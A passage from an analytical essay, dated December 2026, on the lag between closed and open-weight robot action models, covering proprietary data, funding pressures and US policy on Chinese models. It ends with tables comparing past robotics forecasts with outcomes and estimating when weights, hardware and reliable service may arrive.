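General language models may matter most. GPT-6 Astra can already move rigid objects with nearly any arm by writing code, without any robot-specific weights. Once an open-weight language model reaches the same level, anyone who downloads it will have this ability, even if its developer never had robots in mind. The lag between closed and open models would then depend on competition among language model developers, who have far more money and people than robotics developers do. Open models would gain slow, simple handling first.

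### What lengthens the lag

Companies collect data from customers' robots that outsiders can't reproduce. Physical Intelligence describes robots running π0.6 that pack real orders in customers' warehouses. When the model makes a mistake, a person steps in, and the recording helps train the next version. These recordings include failures that seldom occur in a laboratory. Customers may not want recordings of their warehouses made public, so even a company that favours openness might be unable to release them.

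Investors also expect income. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that Physical Intelligence wants to raise at least $1 billion. It is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download, which helps explain the move from open weights to a hosted service. Selling access is also difficult. 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* lists customers who want the model on their own premises, projects that need custom work, rules on data, and disputes over who is responsible for the result. Customers can run open weights on their own premises, so demand for them will remain.

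Politics could slow the spread of Chinese models in the United States. The Record reported on 20 November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees want to bar Chinese models with downloadable weights from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. These are recommendations, and the companies the chairs cite use the models for software, not robots. If the recommendations became law, a US warehouse with federal contracts might have to avoid LingBot-VLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Hobbyists and companies elsewhere could still use them.

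Such a rule would have to define carefully what counts as a Chinese model. According to Kadam and Parsa, the vision-language part of GR00T N1.7 has the architecture of Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A broad ban could therefore affect the main American open model for humanoids. A narrow ban, combined with funding for American models, could even shorten the lag. NVIDIA already presents its open models, including those for robotics, as a way to advance US technology leadership.

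### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts of when weights will appear have held up better than forecasts of when robots will be useful.

| Date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Rodney Brooks: no robot that can get around almost any US home before 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product or 2035 as an affordable one | Still plausible |
| September 2022 | Elon Musk: Tesla's Optimus for under $20,000 in three to five years | Open until September 2027 |
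| June 2024 | Musk: more than 1,000 Optimus robots working at Tesla in 2025 | Missed |
| September 2025 | Sergey Levine: a median of about five years until a robot can run a household | Open until about 2030 |
| March 2026 | NVIDIA: GR00T N2 available by the end of the year | Weights due in December |

Brooks's forecast has held up so far. Wheeled robots running π0.5 tidied rooms in unfamiliar homes eight months before 2026, but his forecast included stairs and narrow passages. Musk's forecast for 2025 failed, as his remarks to investors in January 2026 confirmed. A company decides when to publish weights, but a useful robot also depends on hands, batteries, suppliers and customers.

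Weights, hardware and reliable service therefore need separate estimates. The ranges below are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| What becomes widely available | Likely range |
|---|---|
| Open weights about as capable as the closed action models of late 2026 | Mid-2027 to the end of 2028 |
| Low-cost arms for simple tabletop tasks | Available now |
| A mobile robot with two arms and capable, durable hands for under $20,000 | 2028 to 2033 |
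| Reliable work on one narrow job in a prepared workplace | 2027 to 2030 |
| Varied housework without remote help | 2030 to 2040 |

The forecast range for the release of weights starts close to the eight months OpenVLA took and allows for the much longer wait since π\*0.6. An early release becomes more likely if NVIDIA releases GR00T 2 on time and outsiders confirm its results. If NVIDIA and the leading Chinese developers also move to hosted services, the release could come later than 2028.

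The price of a robot's body is no longer the main hardware difficulty. Unitree's R1 and 1X's NEO already cost $20,000 or less, but the R1 lacks useful hands and NEO still needs remote operators for some chores. Hands that survive years of daily use are not yet available in that price range.

The arrival of reliable service is the hardest to predict because the last few percentage points of success rate take so much testing. A developer can release a model with a 90% success rate the day it finishes training, but proving a very low failure rate takes thousands of attempts, which a household robot would have to make in many different homes. Faster progress in AI would shorten training but do less to speed up wear tests and safety approvals.
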